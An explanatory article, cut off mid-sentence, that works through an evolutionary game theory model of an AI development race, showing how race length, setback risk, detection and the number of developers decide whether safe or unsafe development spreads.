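# Evolutionary game theory of an AI development race: how the time to AI supremacy affects safety

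## What is the AI race game, and what does "evolution" mean in it?

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. It began in biology, as a way to explain contests between animals, and economists and other social scientists now use it widely. In 2020 The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts applied it to competition between AI developers. Their article *To Regulate or Not*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes an idealised race in which developers compete to be first with a dominant AI product in some field, a position it calls domain supremacy. Each developer can take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster.

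The game is meant to identify when developers who cut corners would displace careful ones, and when that displacement would leave developers as a group worse off. A regulator has a clear reason to step in only where both happen. Much of the answer depends on how long the race is likely to last.

They built a model because they had no easy access to data on such a race. In *To regulate or not*, a preprint of the same work, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) also pointed to a more general obstacle, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used. A regulator who waits for evidence may therefore wait too long. A model can at least show what would follow under stated conditions.

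People disagreed about whether an AI race was under way at all. The journal article calls the race "alleged" and cites the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that situations people believe to be real have real consequences. Developers who fear missing out may drop precautions even if the competition is largely imaginary. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) still warn that talk of a contest between the United States and China can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. The model does not settle whether a race exists. Its developers copy rivals who have earned more, and the largest earnings come from a prize that the modeller assumes, so the results are conditional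 on there being a race with such a prize.

The model took about two years to reach its published form. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) proposed a research programme and included a first version of the model with two developers. It aimed to study how teams adapt their behaviour over time, which the best-known earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had left out. In this first version, developers raced to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform a broad set of intellectual tasks, and a disaster could happen only at the end of the race. Santos joined for a preprint in July 2019, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, which the group then revised and renamed. By the time of the journal article, developers were racing for supremacy in a single domain, and the title included the word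 "idealised". The number of rounds had also become random, which affects how to interpret the results.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how well each player does under every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move, though the players may not like the result.

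The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each ends with 2 if both give and 1 if both keep. If only Rose gives, Bill has both caps, worth 3 to him, and she has nothing. Whatever Rose does, Bill gets 1 more by keeping, and the same holds for Rose. Keeping therefore dominates giving, so both keep and end with 1 each, when they could have had 2.

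A coordination game has a different structure. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives each hunter a payoff of 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Neither move dominates, because each hunter does best by matching what they expect the other to do. The game therefore has two equilibria, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares. The first is better for both hunters, but doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a book also called *The Stag Hunt*, describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit.

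The difference matters for policy because trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by exploiting them. In a stag hunt, assurance that the other player will cooperate can be enough for a player to do the same. Depending on its settings, the AI race can be either game or neither.

### One round of the race

The race proceeds in rounds, each representing one step of development. In each round, each of two developers chooses Safe or Unsafe. A Safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An Unsafe developer skips that cost and moves at speed s > 1. The two developers then split the round's fixed benefit b, which comes from the market for intermediate AI products, in proportion to their speeds.

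In each round, an Unsafe developer is found out with probability p_fo. Customers then refuse its product, and it earns nothing in that round. If its rival has not also been found out, the rival takes the whole market. The table shows a developer's payoffs, first without detection and then with p_fo = 0.5. It uses c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, as Han and colleagues do in most of their figures.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in the round | No detection | p_fo = 0.5 |
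|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Two Safe developers split the market of 4 equally and each pay 1 for precautions, which leaves each with 1. When a Safe developer meets an undetected Unsafe one, their speeds are 1 and 1.5, so they get 1.6 and 2.4 of the market, and the Safe developer keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions. Two undetected Unsafe developers are equally fast and get 2 each. The last row has a squared term because inspection may catch only one of the two. An Unsafe developer goes undetected with probability 1 − p_fo, and then receives b/2 if its rival is also undetected or all of b if its rival is caught. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − p_fo²) × b/2.

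Without detection, Unsafe dominates in a single round, as in the story of the caps. But the round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe developers earn 2 each, while two Safe ones earn 1 each. Within a round, speed only moves money from one developer to the other, and precautions only add costs. A single round therefore gives developers no reason, individually or collectively, to pay for safety. That reason has to come from the risk of disaster, which applies to the race as a whole.

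### The prize, the setback and the length of the race

The first developer to reach supremacy wins the prize B, which is much larger than b, and developers that arrive together share it. A Safe developer needs W rounds on average to reach supremacy, while an Unsafe developer needs W/s and always beats a rival that is Safe throughout. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the Unsafe developer arrives after about 67 rounds.

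A developer that skips precautions risks a setback, such as an accident or scandal, that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer that is Unsafe in every round, and it is proportionally lower for one that is Unsafe in only some rounds. A developer that skips precautions half of the time therefore runs a risk of p_r/2, and one that never skips them runs none. In the basic model, a setback destroys only the careless developer's gains. This leaves out much of what people fear from AI accidents, although in other versions of the model rivals share the damage.

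The length W needs some care. As Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, explains in a short summary of his own work, the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. After each round there is a probability ω that the race needs another one, and the average number of rounds is then

W = 1/(1 − ω).

If ω is 0.9, the race lasts 10 rounds on average, and if ω is 0.99, it lasts 100, though any particular race may be much shorter or longer. The preprint instead assumed a fixed number of rounds, W. The change matters because players who know which round is last can reason backwards from it. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so behaving well in it brings no later benefit, and the same then holds for the round before, and so on back to the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from indefinite ones in his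 comments on the earliest prisoner's dilemma experiment. He also saw that an indefinite game can be treated as having a fixed chance of ending at each stage. Han and colleagues treat the race this way, which also suits the subject because no developer knows how many steps remain.

W counts steps of development, not years, so a race of 100 rounds could take ten months or ten decades without any change in the results. The results depend on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the benefit b that developers earn as they go. In the paper, a race is "early" (short) when B/W is far above b and "late" (long) when it is far below. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, the two are equal at W = 2,500. A race of 100 rounds is then clearly short, since the prize is worth 100 per round, and a race of a million rounds is clearly long, since the prize adds only 0.01 per round.

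Doubling the prize therefore has the same effect on developers as halving the length of the race. A prize of 20,000 after 200 rounds gives the same incentives as a prize of 10,000 after 100. Time horizons in the model are thus always relative to the size of the prize. The race becomes shorter in this sense when a breakthrough brings supremacy closer, and also when investors decide that supremacy is worth more than they had thought.

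### Three strategies and their payoffs

A strategy is a rule for the whole race, and Han and colleagues allow three. An Always Safe developer takes precautions in every round, and an Always Unsafe developer never does. A Conditionally Safe developer takes precautions in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. This rule, known as tit-for-tat, does well against unconditional defectors in many repeated games. They included it because companies and countries that see a rival cutting corners may well start doing the same.

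The average payoff per round for each pairing is the income from the rounds plus the prize, adjusted for the risk of a setback and divided by the number of rounds played. π(S,U) is the round payoff to a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one, and the other three combinations are written the same way. The average payoffs to the developer named on the left are as follows.

| | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe | against Conditionally Safe |
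|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | B/2W + π(S,S) | π(S,U) | B/2W + π(S,S) |
| **Always Unsafe** | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + π(U,S)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/2W + π(U,U)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (s/W) π(U,S) + (1 − s/W) π(U,U)] |
| **Conditionally Safe** | B/2W + π(S,S) | (s/W) π(S,U) + (1 − s/W) π(U,U) | B/2W + π(S,S) |

Two Always Safe developers finish together after W rounds, so each receives half the prize, or B/(2W) per round, on top of the ordinary round payoff. An Always Safe developer facing an Always Unsafe one receives only the ordinary round payoff. The Always Unsafe developer wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, or sB/W per round, and keeps all of this with probability 1 − p_r. Two Always Unsafe developers tie and share the prize, and each bears the full risk of a setback.

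Payoffs are averaged per round, so developers gain by finishing early. Two Always Unsafe developers share the same prize as two Always Safe ones, but they reach it sooner, so their prize per round is s times as large before accounting for the risk of a setback. An earlier prize may not be worth that much more to a company, but the model assumes it is, and this assumption considerably affects the results for short races.

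When no Unsafe developer is present, Conditionally Safe developers behave exactly like Always Safe ones, because everyone starts Safe and nobody gives them a reason to change. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe developer is Safe for one round and Unsafe for the remaining W/s − 1. The first round is a fraction s/W of the race, which is where the weights in the table come from. The Conditionally Safe developer also loses the prize, because it falls behind in that round and never catches up.

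The same matrix entry does not discount the Conditionally Safe developer's payoff for the risk of a setback. By the rule stated earlier, it should, because a developer that has followed its rival into unsafe work skips precautions in nearly every round and so faces a setback with probability close to p_r. The omission probably dates from the early 2019 version, in which only the winner could suffer a disaster, and a Conditionally Safe developer never wins against an Always Unsafe one. Numerically, the omission hardly matters in a short race, but it makes reciprocity look considerably better than it should in a long one.

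The next table fills in the matrix for a prize of 10,000, a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection, with the other values as before. Only the length of the race differs between the two columns.

| Pairing (payoff to the first-named) | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 61.0 | 0.966 |
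| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 30.8 | 0.803 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.000 |
| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 60.8 | 0.806 |

The first four rows show a prisoner's dilemma in the short race and a stag hunt in the long one. In the short race, a developer whose rival is Always Safe earns 51.0 by being safe and 61.0 by being unsafe. If the rival is Always Unsafe, the developer earns 0.6 by being safe and 30.8 by being unsafe. Being unsafe earns more in both cases, yet two unsafe developers earn 30.8 each, when they would earn 51.0 each if both were safe. This makes the short race a prisoner's dilemma. The long race is a stag hunt because each developer does better by matching its rival. It earns slightly more by being safe if the rival is safe (1.005 against 0.966), and more by being unsafe if the rival is unsafe (0.803 against 0.600). The technology,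 the market and the danger are the same in both columns, so the difference between the games comes only from the length of the race.

The fifth row shows the effect of the missing discount for setback risk. In the long race, a Conditionally Safe developer earns 2.000 against an Always Unsafe rival, which earns 0.806, although the two behave identically after the first round. Applying the setback risk would lower the Conditionally Safe developer's payoff to about 0.8 and remove most of its advantage.

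Han and colleagues judge outcomes by social welfare, which in the model means the developers' average payoff. This measure excludes users and anyone else a failed product might hurt, so "collectively preferred" means preferred for the industry as a whole.

### Evolution as imitation

Classical game theory uses the payoff table to work out what perfectly rational players would do. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population of players who follow fixed rules, with the more successful rules becoming more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) begins the field's history with Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 explained why many species have about as many males as females. When females are in surplus, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female can, so a tendency to produce sons spreads until the surplus is gone. The value of each sex therefore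 depends on how common the other is. John Maynard Smith and George Price applied this reasoning to animal conflict in 1973.

In the AI race game, "evolution" means cultural change, which the encyclopedia's entry describes as a change in beliefs and norms over time. The mathematics doesn't require genes. Developers in the model don't die or have offspring, but observe one another and copy what seems to work. For organisations that act under great uncertainty, this is arguably a more believable assumption than perfect foresight. Its limitation is that developers in the model never think ahead, so they will imitate a reckless rival that has so far been lucky.

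Han and colleagues imagine a population of Z developers, usually 100, in which every developer races against the others in pairs. A developer's success is its average payoff over these encounters. If k developers in the population follow strategy A and the remaining Z − k follow strategy B, and Π(A,B) stands for the entry in the payoff matrix for A against B, then an A-developer earns on average

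[(k − 1) × Π(A,A) + (Z − k) × Π(A,B)] / (Z − 1),

because it meets k − 1 others of its own kind and Z − k of the other. From time to time a developer compares itself with another one chosen at random. If its own payoff is f₁ and the other's is f₂, it adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

This is the Fermi function, borrowed from physics. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. The probability rises as the other developer's payoff increases relative to one's own, but it never reaches 0 or 1, so developers sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake. The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and the population drifts at random, while at very high values developers nearly always copy a developer with a higher payoff. Most of the published figures use β = 0.1, which is a modelling choice and not an estimate from companies'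 behaviour. With this value, a payoff gap of 10 leads to imitation 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 1 only 52.5 per cent. Payoffs differ by tens of units in a short race and by fractions of one in a long race, so they influence imitation far more in a short race, even with the same β.

Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so developers in the model also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which corresponds to a mutation in biology. To keep the calculation simple, the model makes these switches so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population therefore never contains more than two strategies at once.

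Everything now depends on how likely a lone challenger is to take over, which is its fixation probability. For a challenger A in a population of B it equals

1 / (1 + Σ Π e^(−β × [A's payoff − B's payoff])),

where the product runs over j from 1 to i, the sum over i from 1 to Z − 1, and the payoffs are those that hold when j developers have adopted A. Put more simply, the challenger has to climb from one follower to 100, and its odds at each step depend on how the two strategies are doing at that point. If payoffs made no difference, every developer would have an equal chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, and the fixation probability would be 1/Z, or 1 per cent.

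In the short race, with the payoffs in the table above, a single Always Unsafe developer among 99 Always Safe ones has about a 65 per cent chance of taking over. A single Always Safe developer has almost no chance of taking over an unsafe population. In the long race, these probabilities are about 1.2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, both near the neutral value of 1 per cent. Always Safe and Conditionally Safe developers earn the same when they meet, so each can replace the other only by drift, with the neutral probability.

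The final step uses these probabilities to calculate the share of time the population spends in each of three states, one for each strategy that all developers might share. From any state, a rare switch introduces one of the other two strategies, each with a probability of one half, and the new strategy takes over with its fixation probability. The shares of time spent in each state over a very long period are called the stationary distribution, and Han and colleagues report them as the frequencies of the strategies. A frequency of 70 per cent for Always Unsafe therefore means that practically all developers are unsafe for 70 per cent of the time, not that 70 companies out of 100 cut corners. The model in this form is of little use for studying industries where safe and unsafe developers coexist.

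There is a shortcut that often makes the full calculation unnecessary. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if a lone A-developer is likelier to take over a population of B than the other way round. In a large population this holds, for any strength of selection, exactly when

Π(A,A) + Π(A,B) > Π(B,A) + Π(B,B).

The two sides are unweighted sums because, over the whole process of a strategy spreading from one player to the entire population, its players face the other strategy about as often as their own. A strategy therefore has to do well against both, and a high payoff against itself may not be enough.

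In the short race, the sum is 51.0 + 0.6 = 51.6 for Always Safe and 61.0 + 30.8 = 91.8 for Always Unsafe, so unsafe behaviour spreads easily. In the long race, two safe developers earn more than any other pair, but Always Unsafe still risk-dominates, with a sum of 1.769 against 1.605 for Always Safe, because a safe developer loses so much when it meets an unsafe one. If these were the only two strategies, the population would be unsafe about 70 per cent of the time.

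A modest chance of detection reverses this in the long race. With p_fo = 0.1, the sums become 1.845 for Always Safe and 1.665 for Always Unsafe, and the population is safe about 70 per cent of the time. In the short race, the same chance of detection leaves the sums almost unchanged, at 51.8 and 91.7, because detection removes the income of a single round and nearly all the income in a short race comes from the prize.

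## Why does a short race favour ignoring safety?

In a short race, precautions cost little money compared with the prize, but they slow a developer down, and a developer that is slower than its rival gets no prize.

In the earlier example, with a prize of 10,000 after an average of 100 rounds, two safe developers each earn 51 per round, 50 of it from the prize. If we ignore the risk of a setback for now, an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the entire prize in about 67 rounds. It earns 152.4 per round, 150 from the prize and 2.4 from the rounds themselves, while its safe rival earns 0.6. Two unsafe developers also finish in about 67 rounds but share the prize, so each earns 77 per round, 75 from the prize and 2 from the rounds themselves.

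A setback risk of p_r multiplies the unsafe developers' payoffs of 152.4 and 77 by (1 − p_r), but leaves the safe developers' payoffs of 51 and 0.6 unchanged. The risk needed for developers to be better off if all of them were safe differs from the risk needed for safe behaviour to spread.

### The two thresholds

Developers are better off all safe than all unsafe when 51 exceeds 77 × (1 − p_r), which requires a setback risk above 0.338. For safety to spread, it has to risk-dominate, meaning that its two payoffs must add up to more than the two unsafe ones:

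51 + 0.6 > (152.4 + 77) × (1 − p_r).

This requires a setback risk above 0.775. Between the two values, developers imitate one another into an outcome that leaves all of them poorer.

The general formulas are easy to derive because the income from individual rounds is too small to matter. We measure payoffs in units of half the prize per round, B/(2W), and write q for s × (1 − p_r), the speed advantage adjusted for the risk of losing everything. The payoffs then reduce to four numbers.

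| | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 2q | q |

All-safe beats all-unsafe when 1 > q, which is the same as

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safety risk-dominates when 1 + 0 > 2q + q, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 the formulas give 0.333 and 0.778, very close to the exact values. The 3 in the second formula comes from counting half-prizes. An unsafe developer wins two half-prizes against a safe rival and one when it ties with an unsafe rival, while a safe developer wins one only against a safe rival. Han and colleagues obtain the same two conditions from the full payoff matrix. The second condition also applies to Conditionally Safe developers, since they lose the prize to an unsafe rival as Always Safe developers do.

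Neither formula contains the cost of precautions, the market income or the probability of detection. If precautions in the example were free, the risk above which safety spreads would fall only from 0.775 to 0.766. A safe developer is at a disadvantage in a short race because it is slow, and covering the cost of its precautions would not make it faster.

The thresholds are calculated for large populations, so simulation is a useful check. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated races of 100 rounds with only Always Safe and Always Unsafe developers. They varied the setback risk from 0 to 1 and the speed advantage from 1 to 5, and used a selection strength of 1, ten times the usual value. When every developer could meet every other, unsafe behaviour prevailed roughly where the formulas predict.

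### Three zones, and what intervention does in each

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. In the compliance zone, where p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe behaviour is best for developers as a group and also spreads. In the innovation zone, where p_r is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe behaviour is best for the group and also spreads. In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, safe behaviour would be best for the group, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

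A rule that forced every developer to be safe would have different effects in each zone. In the innovation zone, at a setback risk of 0.2, developers earn 61.6 each when all are unsafe, and the rule would cut that by about a sixth. In the dilemma zone, at a risk of 0.6, it would raise their income from 30.8 to 51. In the compliance zone, at a risk of 0.9, Han and colleagues expect it to change nothing, because developers would end up safe anyway.

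The stakes also rise with risk within the dilemma zone. In the units used above, developers earn 1 if all are safe and q if all are unsafe. The value of q falls from 1 at the lower edge of the zone to one third at the upper edge, where developers lose two thirds of what they could earn. The loss is therefore greatest just below the risk at which safety takes over without help in the model. A regulator could do much more harm by wrongly assuming that a race has reached the compliance zone than by slightly misjudging the lower threshold.

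In an article for a general readership, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. The thresholds support this claim only for races in the dilemma zone, and a regulator needs estimates of both the setback risk and the speed advantage to know whether a race is in that zone. Han, Santos and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that even a regulator who knows how long the race will last still needs data on risk and gain, which rarely exist early in a technology's development.

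The word "innovation" can also mislead. With s = 1.5, the innovation zone includes races in which an unsafe developer has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. Speed counts as beneficial there because the model includes only the developers' income. A later section considers whether the zone would remain if other people bore part of the damage.

### The dilemma zone contains two different games

Han and colleagues treat the dilemma zone as a single region, but the payoffs change character partway through it. Suppose every developer is safe and one considers cutting corners. It would earn 2q where it now earns 1, so it gains by switching only if q is above one half. Universal safety therefore becomes an equilibrium once

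p_r > 1 − 1/(2s),

which is 0.667 for s = 1.5. Below this value the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a coordination game like the stag hunt.

The next table shows one setback risk from each of the four ranges. In every row, a safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one.

| Setback risk | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Type of game | What spreads |
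|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Unsafe dominates and is best for all | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Coordination game | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Coordination game | Safe |

What separates the last two rows is how much company a safe developer needs. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of the field's mathematics, give the tipping point for any coordination game. If a and b are what strategy A earns against A and against B, and c and d are what B earns against A and against B, then A does better than B once its share of a large population exceeds

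x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

(These letters stand for the four payoffs, not for the benefit and cost in the race.) With safety as strategy A, the tipping point is 81 per cent at a setback risk of 0.7 and 17 per cent at 0.9. A strategy is risk-dominant when its tipping point is below 50 per cent, which means it wins from more than half of all possible starting points. An industry that began evenly split between the two behaviours would become unsafe at a risk of 0.7 and safe at 0.9.

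The distinction affects how long an intervention has to last. At a setback risk of 0.5, a safe industry becomes unsafe once the regulator leaves, because the first developer to cut corners earns 76 while the others earn 51. At 0.7, that developer would earn less than its safe rivals. With 100 developers and the usual selection strength of 0.1, the fixation formula gives it about one chance in 1,100 of converting the industry, compared with one in 100 if payoffs had no influence. A regulator who got more than 81 per cent of developers to be safe could then stop intervening for a long time. In the model, however, the industry would not reach that point by itself, because a lone safe developer has practically no chance of converting an unsafe industry.

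The size of the speed advantage moves all three thresholds, as the following approximate values show.

| Speed advantage s | Safety is best for all above | Universal safety is an equilibrium above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A larger speed advantage for unsafe developers raises the risk needed for safety to spread and narrows the dilemma zone. The width of the zone is 2/(3s), which is about 0.61 when unsafe developers are 10 per cent faster and 0.13 when they are five times as fast. When unsafe development is very fast, it benefits the group even at considerable risk, so much of what would have been a dilemma becomes innovation. When the advantage is small, the group gains almost nothing from speed, but a single developer wins the same prize whether it finishes slightly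 earlier or much earlier.

For this reason, slowing unsafe developers down helps less than it might seem. As s approaches 1, the setback risk needed for safety to spread falls towards two thirds, but no further. If the risk is below two thirds, any speed advantage is enough for unsafe behaviour to spread. This happens because the winner takes the whole prize, and a race with a valuable second place would behave differently.

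### Why an unsafe industry may stay unsafe

All-unsafe remains an equilibrium in the compliance zone, even though safe behaviour is supposed to win there. With a setback risk of 0.9, a developer in an unsafe industry earns 7.7 by staying unsafe and 0.6 by becoming safe, because a safe developer loses the prize to whichever rival it meets. A developer would gain by switching alone only if the setback risk were above 0.992. In the compliance zone, a population moves from unsafe to safe more easily than the other way round, but this doesn't determine how long either move takes.

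With a setback risk of 0.9 and no detection, a single Always Safe developer among 99 Always Unsafe ones is about twice as likely at the first step to switch to Always Unsafe as to be copied by another developer. Safe behaviour becomes more likely to spread than to decline only when 18 of the 100 developers are safe, so it has to spread that far by luck. By the fixation formula, its chance of taking over the population is about 0.015 per cent, or one in 6,600, compared with 1 per cent under neutral drift.

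Han and colleagues illustrate the compliance zone with the same setback risk but a detection probability of 0.5. With those values, the formula gives a lone Always Safe developer about 0.09 times its chance of taking over the population under neutral drift, compared with 0.015 times without detection. Detection helps because a safe developer earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival when half of the unsafe rounds are detected, and 0.6 when none are. This barely changes the thresholds, but it reduces the disadvantage of safe developers while they are few, and their chance of taking over depends on many successive steps.

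Without detection, a Conditionally Safe challenger's chance of taking over is about 0.11 times the neutral chance, several times higher than an Always Safe challenger's. It has this advantage because its payoff isn't discounted for the risk of a setback. With the discount, it would do worse than an Always Safe developer.

The published frequencies describe the very long run, so they don't show how long developers take to become safe. At a setback risk of 0.9, unsafe developers have almost no chance of taking over a safe population, so in the stationary distribution developers are safe almost all of the time, however long they took to get there. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied how long populations take to approach their stationary distribution. They found that in coordination games a population quickly settles near one of the two uniform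 states, depending on where it started. The probability of finding it near the other state then grows very slowly, over a time that increases exponentially with the size of the population. Stronger selection lengthens this time, because developers who copy success more reliably are less likely to make the run of mistakes needed to move the population to the other state.

The race game shows both effects. Doubling the population from 100 to 200 lowers the lone safe developer's chance of taking over from one in 6,600 to about one in 3.4 million. With 100 developers, raising the selection strength from 0.1 to 1, the value Cimpeanu and colleagues use in their simulations, lowers it to about one in 10²⁸. More generally, *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* reports that a single newcomer's chance of taking over can shrink exponentially as the population grows.

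In a small industry, the obstacle may hardly exist. With 10 developers and a selection strength of 0.1, a lone safe developer has a 9.3 per cent chance of taking over, against 10 per cent under neutral drift. At a selection strength of 1, that chance drops to about one in 84,000. The delay depends heavily on how closely developers imitate whoever is earning most, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The model also can't predict how long the delay would last, because it assumes that new strategies appear very rarely but doesn't specify a rate.

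The claim that intervention has no effect in the compliance zone is true only of the eventual outcome. Intervention could bring that outcome about far sooner in an industry that starts out unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.9, persuading 18 developers out of 100 to be safe at the same time would be enough to tip the odds towards safety. Han and colleagues do allow that encouraging developers to adopt the right behaviour sooner might be useful in this zone, but they have in mind developers who are still experimenting and pay little attention to what succeeds.

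### What changes with more than two developers

In their supplementary analysis, Han and colleagues extend the race from two developers to N, with the fastest sharing the prize. The condition for safety to be best for the group stays at 1 − 1/s, because a larger group divides the prize into smaller shares whether everyone is safe or everyone is unsafe. But the condition for safety to spread becomes much harder to meet.

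To see why, look at who gets the prize in each possible mix of strategies. Safe developers share it only when all N are safe, and each then receives 1/N of it. If there is even one unsafe developer in the group, the safe ones get none. A single unsafe developer takes the whole prize, two take half each, three take a third each, and so on up to N. Risk dominance in a group compares the sums of these payoffs over all the mixes a strategy could meet while it spreads. The safe sum is 1/N, and the unsafe sum is s × (1 − p_r) × H_N, where

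H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

is known as the N-th harmonic number. Safety therefore spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

For two developers, H_N is 1.5 and N × H_N is 3, so the formula agrees with the earlier one. The table gives results for s = 1.5. Its third column shows the risk above which no developer in an all-safe group would gain by cutting corners. This threshold is 1 − 1/(N × s), by the same reasoning as for two developers.

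| Developers in the race | H_N | Universal safety is an equilibrium above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 2.283 | 0.867 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 2.929 | 0.933 | 0.977 |

With ten developers, the dilemma zone runs from a setback risk of 0.33 to nearly 0.98. Han and colleagues write that the compliance zone disappears as the group grows. Strictly, it shrinks towards zero but never vanishes. Even so, a policymaker would be unlikely to let a race run without intervening if ignoring safety led to disaster 98 times out of 100.

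The temptation to ignore safety grows with the number of competitors, because a developer in a safe group of ten expects a tenth of the prize but could have all of it by cutting corners. Caution also becomes less likely to succeed, because one unsafe entrant is enough to deprive all the safe developers of the prize. If 10 per cent of the developers in a large population are unsafe, a safe developer has a 90 per cent chance of meeting only safe competitors in a race of two, 66 per cent in a race of five and 39 per cent in a race of ten.

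There is little evidence so far on whether real decision-makers respond to the number of competitors this way. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a version of the race in groups of three to five, using Han and colleagues' formulas for the income from each round. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the prize was worth about 11 per round against a round benefit of 4, making it much less dominant than in the race above, and only winners risked a setback. The language models also chose moves from a prompt, whereas the theory concerns which behaviour spreads when developers copy one another over many races.

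## Why does a long race favour safety, and can there be too much of it?

In a race of a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round, while the market is worth 4 in every round. An Always Unsafe developer still reaches supremacy before an Always Safe one, but getting there first hardly affects what either earns. The safe developer gives up part of its market share and pays for its precautions, but it runs no risk of losing everything.

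This makes an unsafe rival much less of a threat to a safe developer. Without detection, an Always Safe developer earns 0.6 per round against an unsafe one, however long the race is. Against another safe developer, it earns 51 per round in the short race but only about 1 in the long race. Its payoff against an unsafe rival is therefore about 1 per cent of its payoff against a safe one in the short race, and 60 per cent in the long race.

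### The long-race thresholds

With the prize left out, the payoff matrix contains only the income from individual rounds, and the unsafe payoffs are still multiplied by (1 − p_r). Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × (1 − p_fo²) × b/2. Han and colleagues compare the two and find that developers are better off all safe when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²)).

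Without detection this becomes p_r > 2c/b, or 0.50 with the usual values. Precautions lower a developer's payoff by 1 per round, which is half of the 2 that an unsafe developer earns against another unsafe one. They therefore benefit the group only if skipping them would cause disaster more than half of the time.

For safety to spread, it has to risk-dominate:

π(S,S) + π(S,U) > (1 − p_r) × [π(U,S) + π(U,U)].

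Without detection, this condition becomes 1 + 0.6 > (1 − p_r) × (2.4 + 2), which requires a setback risk (p_r) above 0.64. When the risk is between 0.50 and 0.64, the long race has the same dilemma as the short one, because safety is best for the group but unsafe behaviour spreads.

The condition for all-safe to be better does not depend on the speed advantage s. In a short race, two unsafe developers gain from speed because they reach the prize sooner. Once the prize is negligible, speed no longer helps them, because two equally fast developers split each round's market in half however fast they are. Detection replaces speed in the condition because it can still reduce what two unsafe developers earn.

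Speed does still matter when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, since it decides how they divide the market. Without detection, the risk above which Always Safe spreads is

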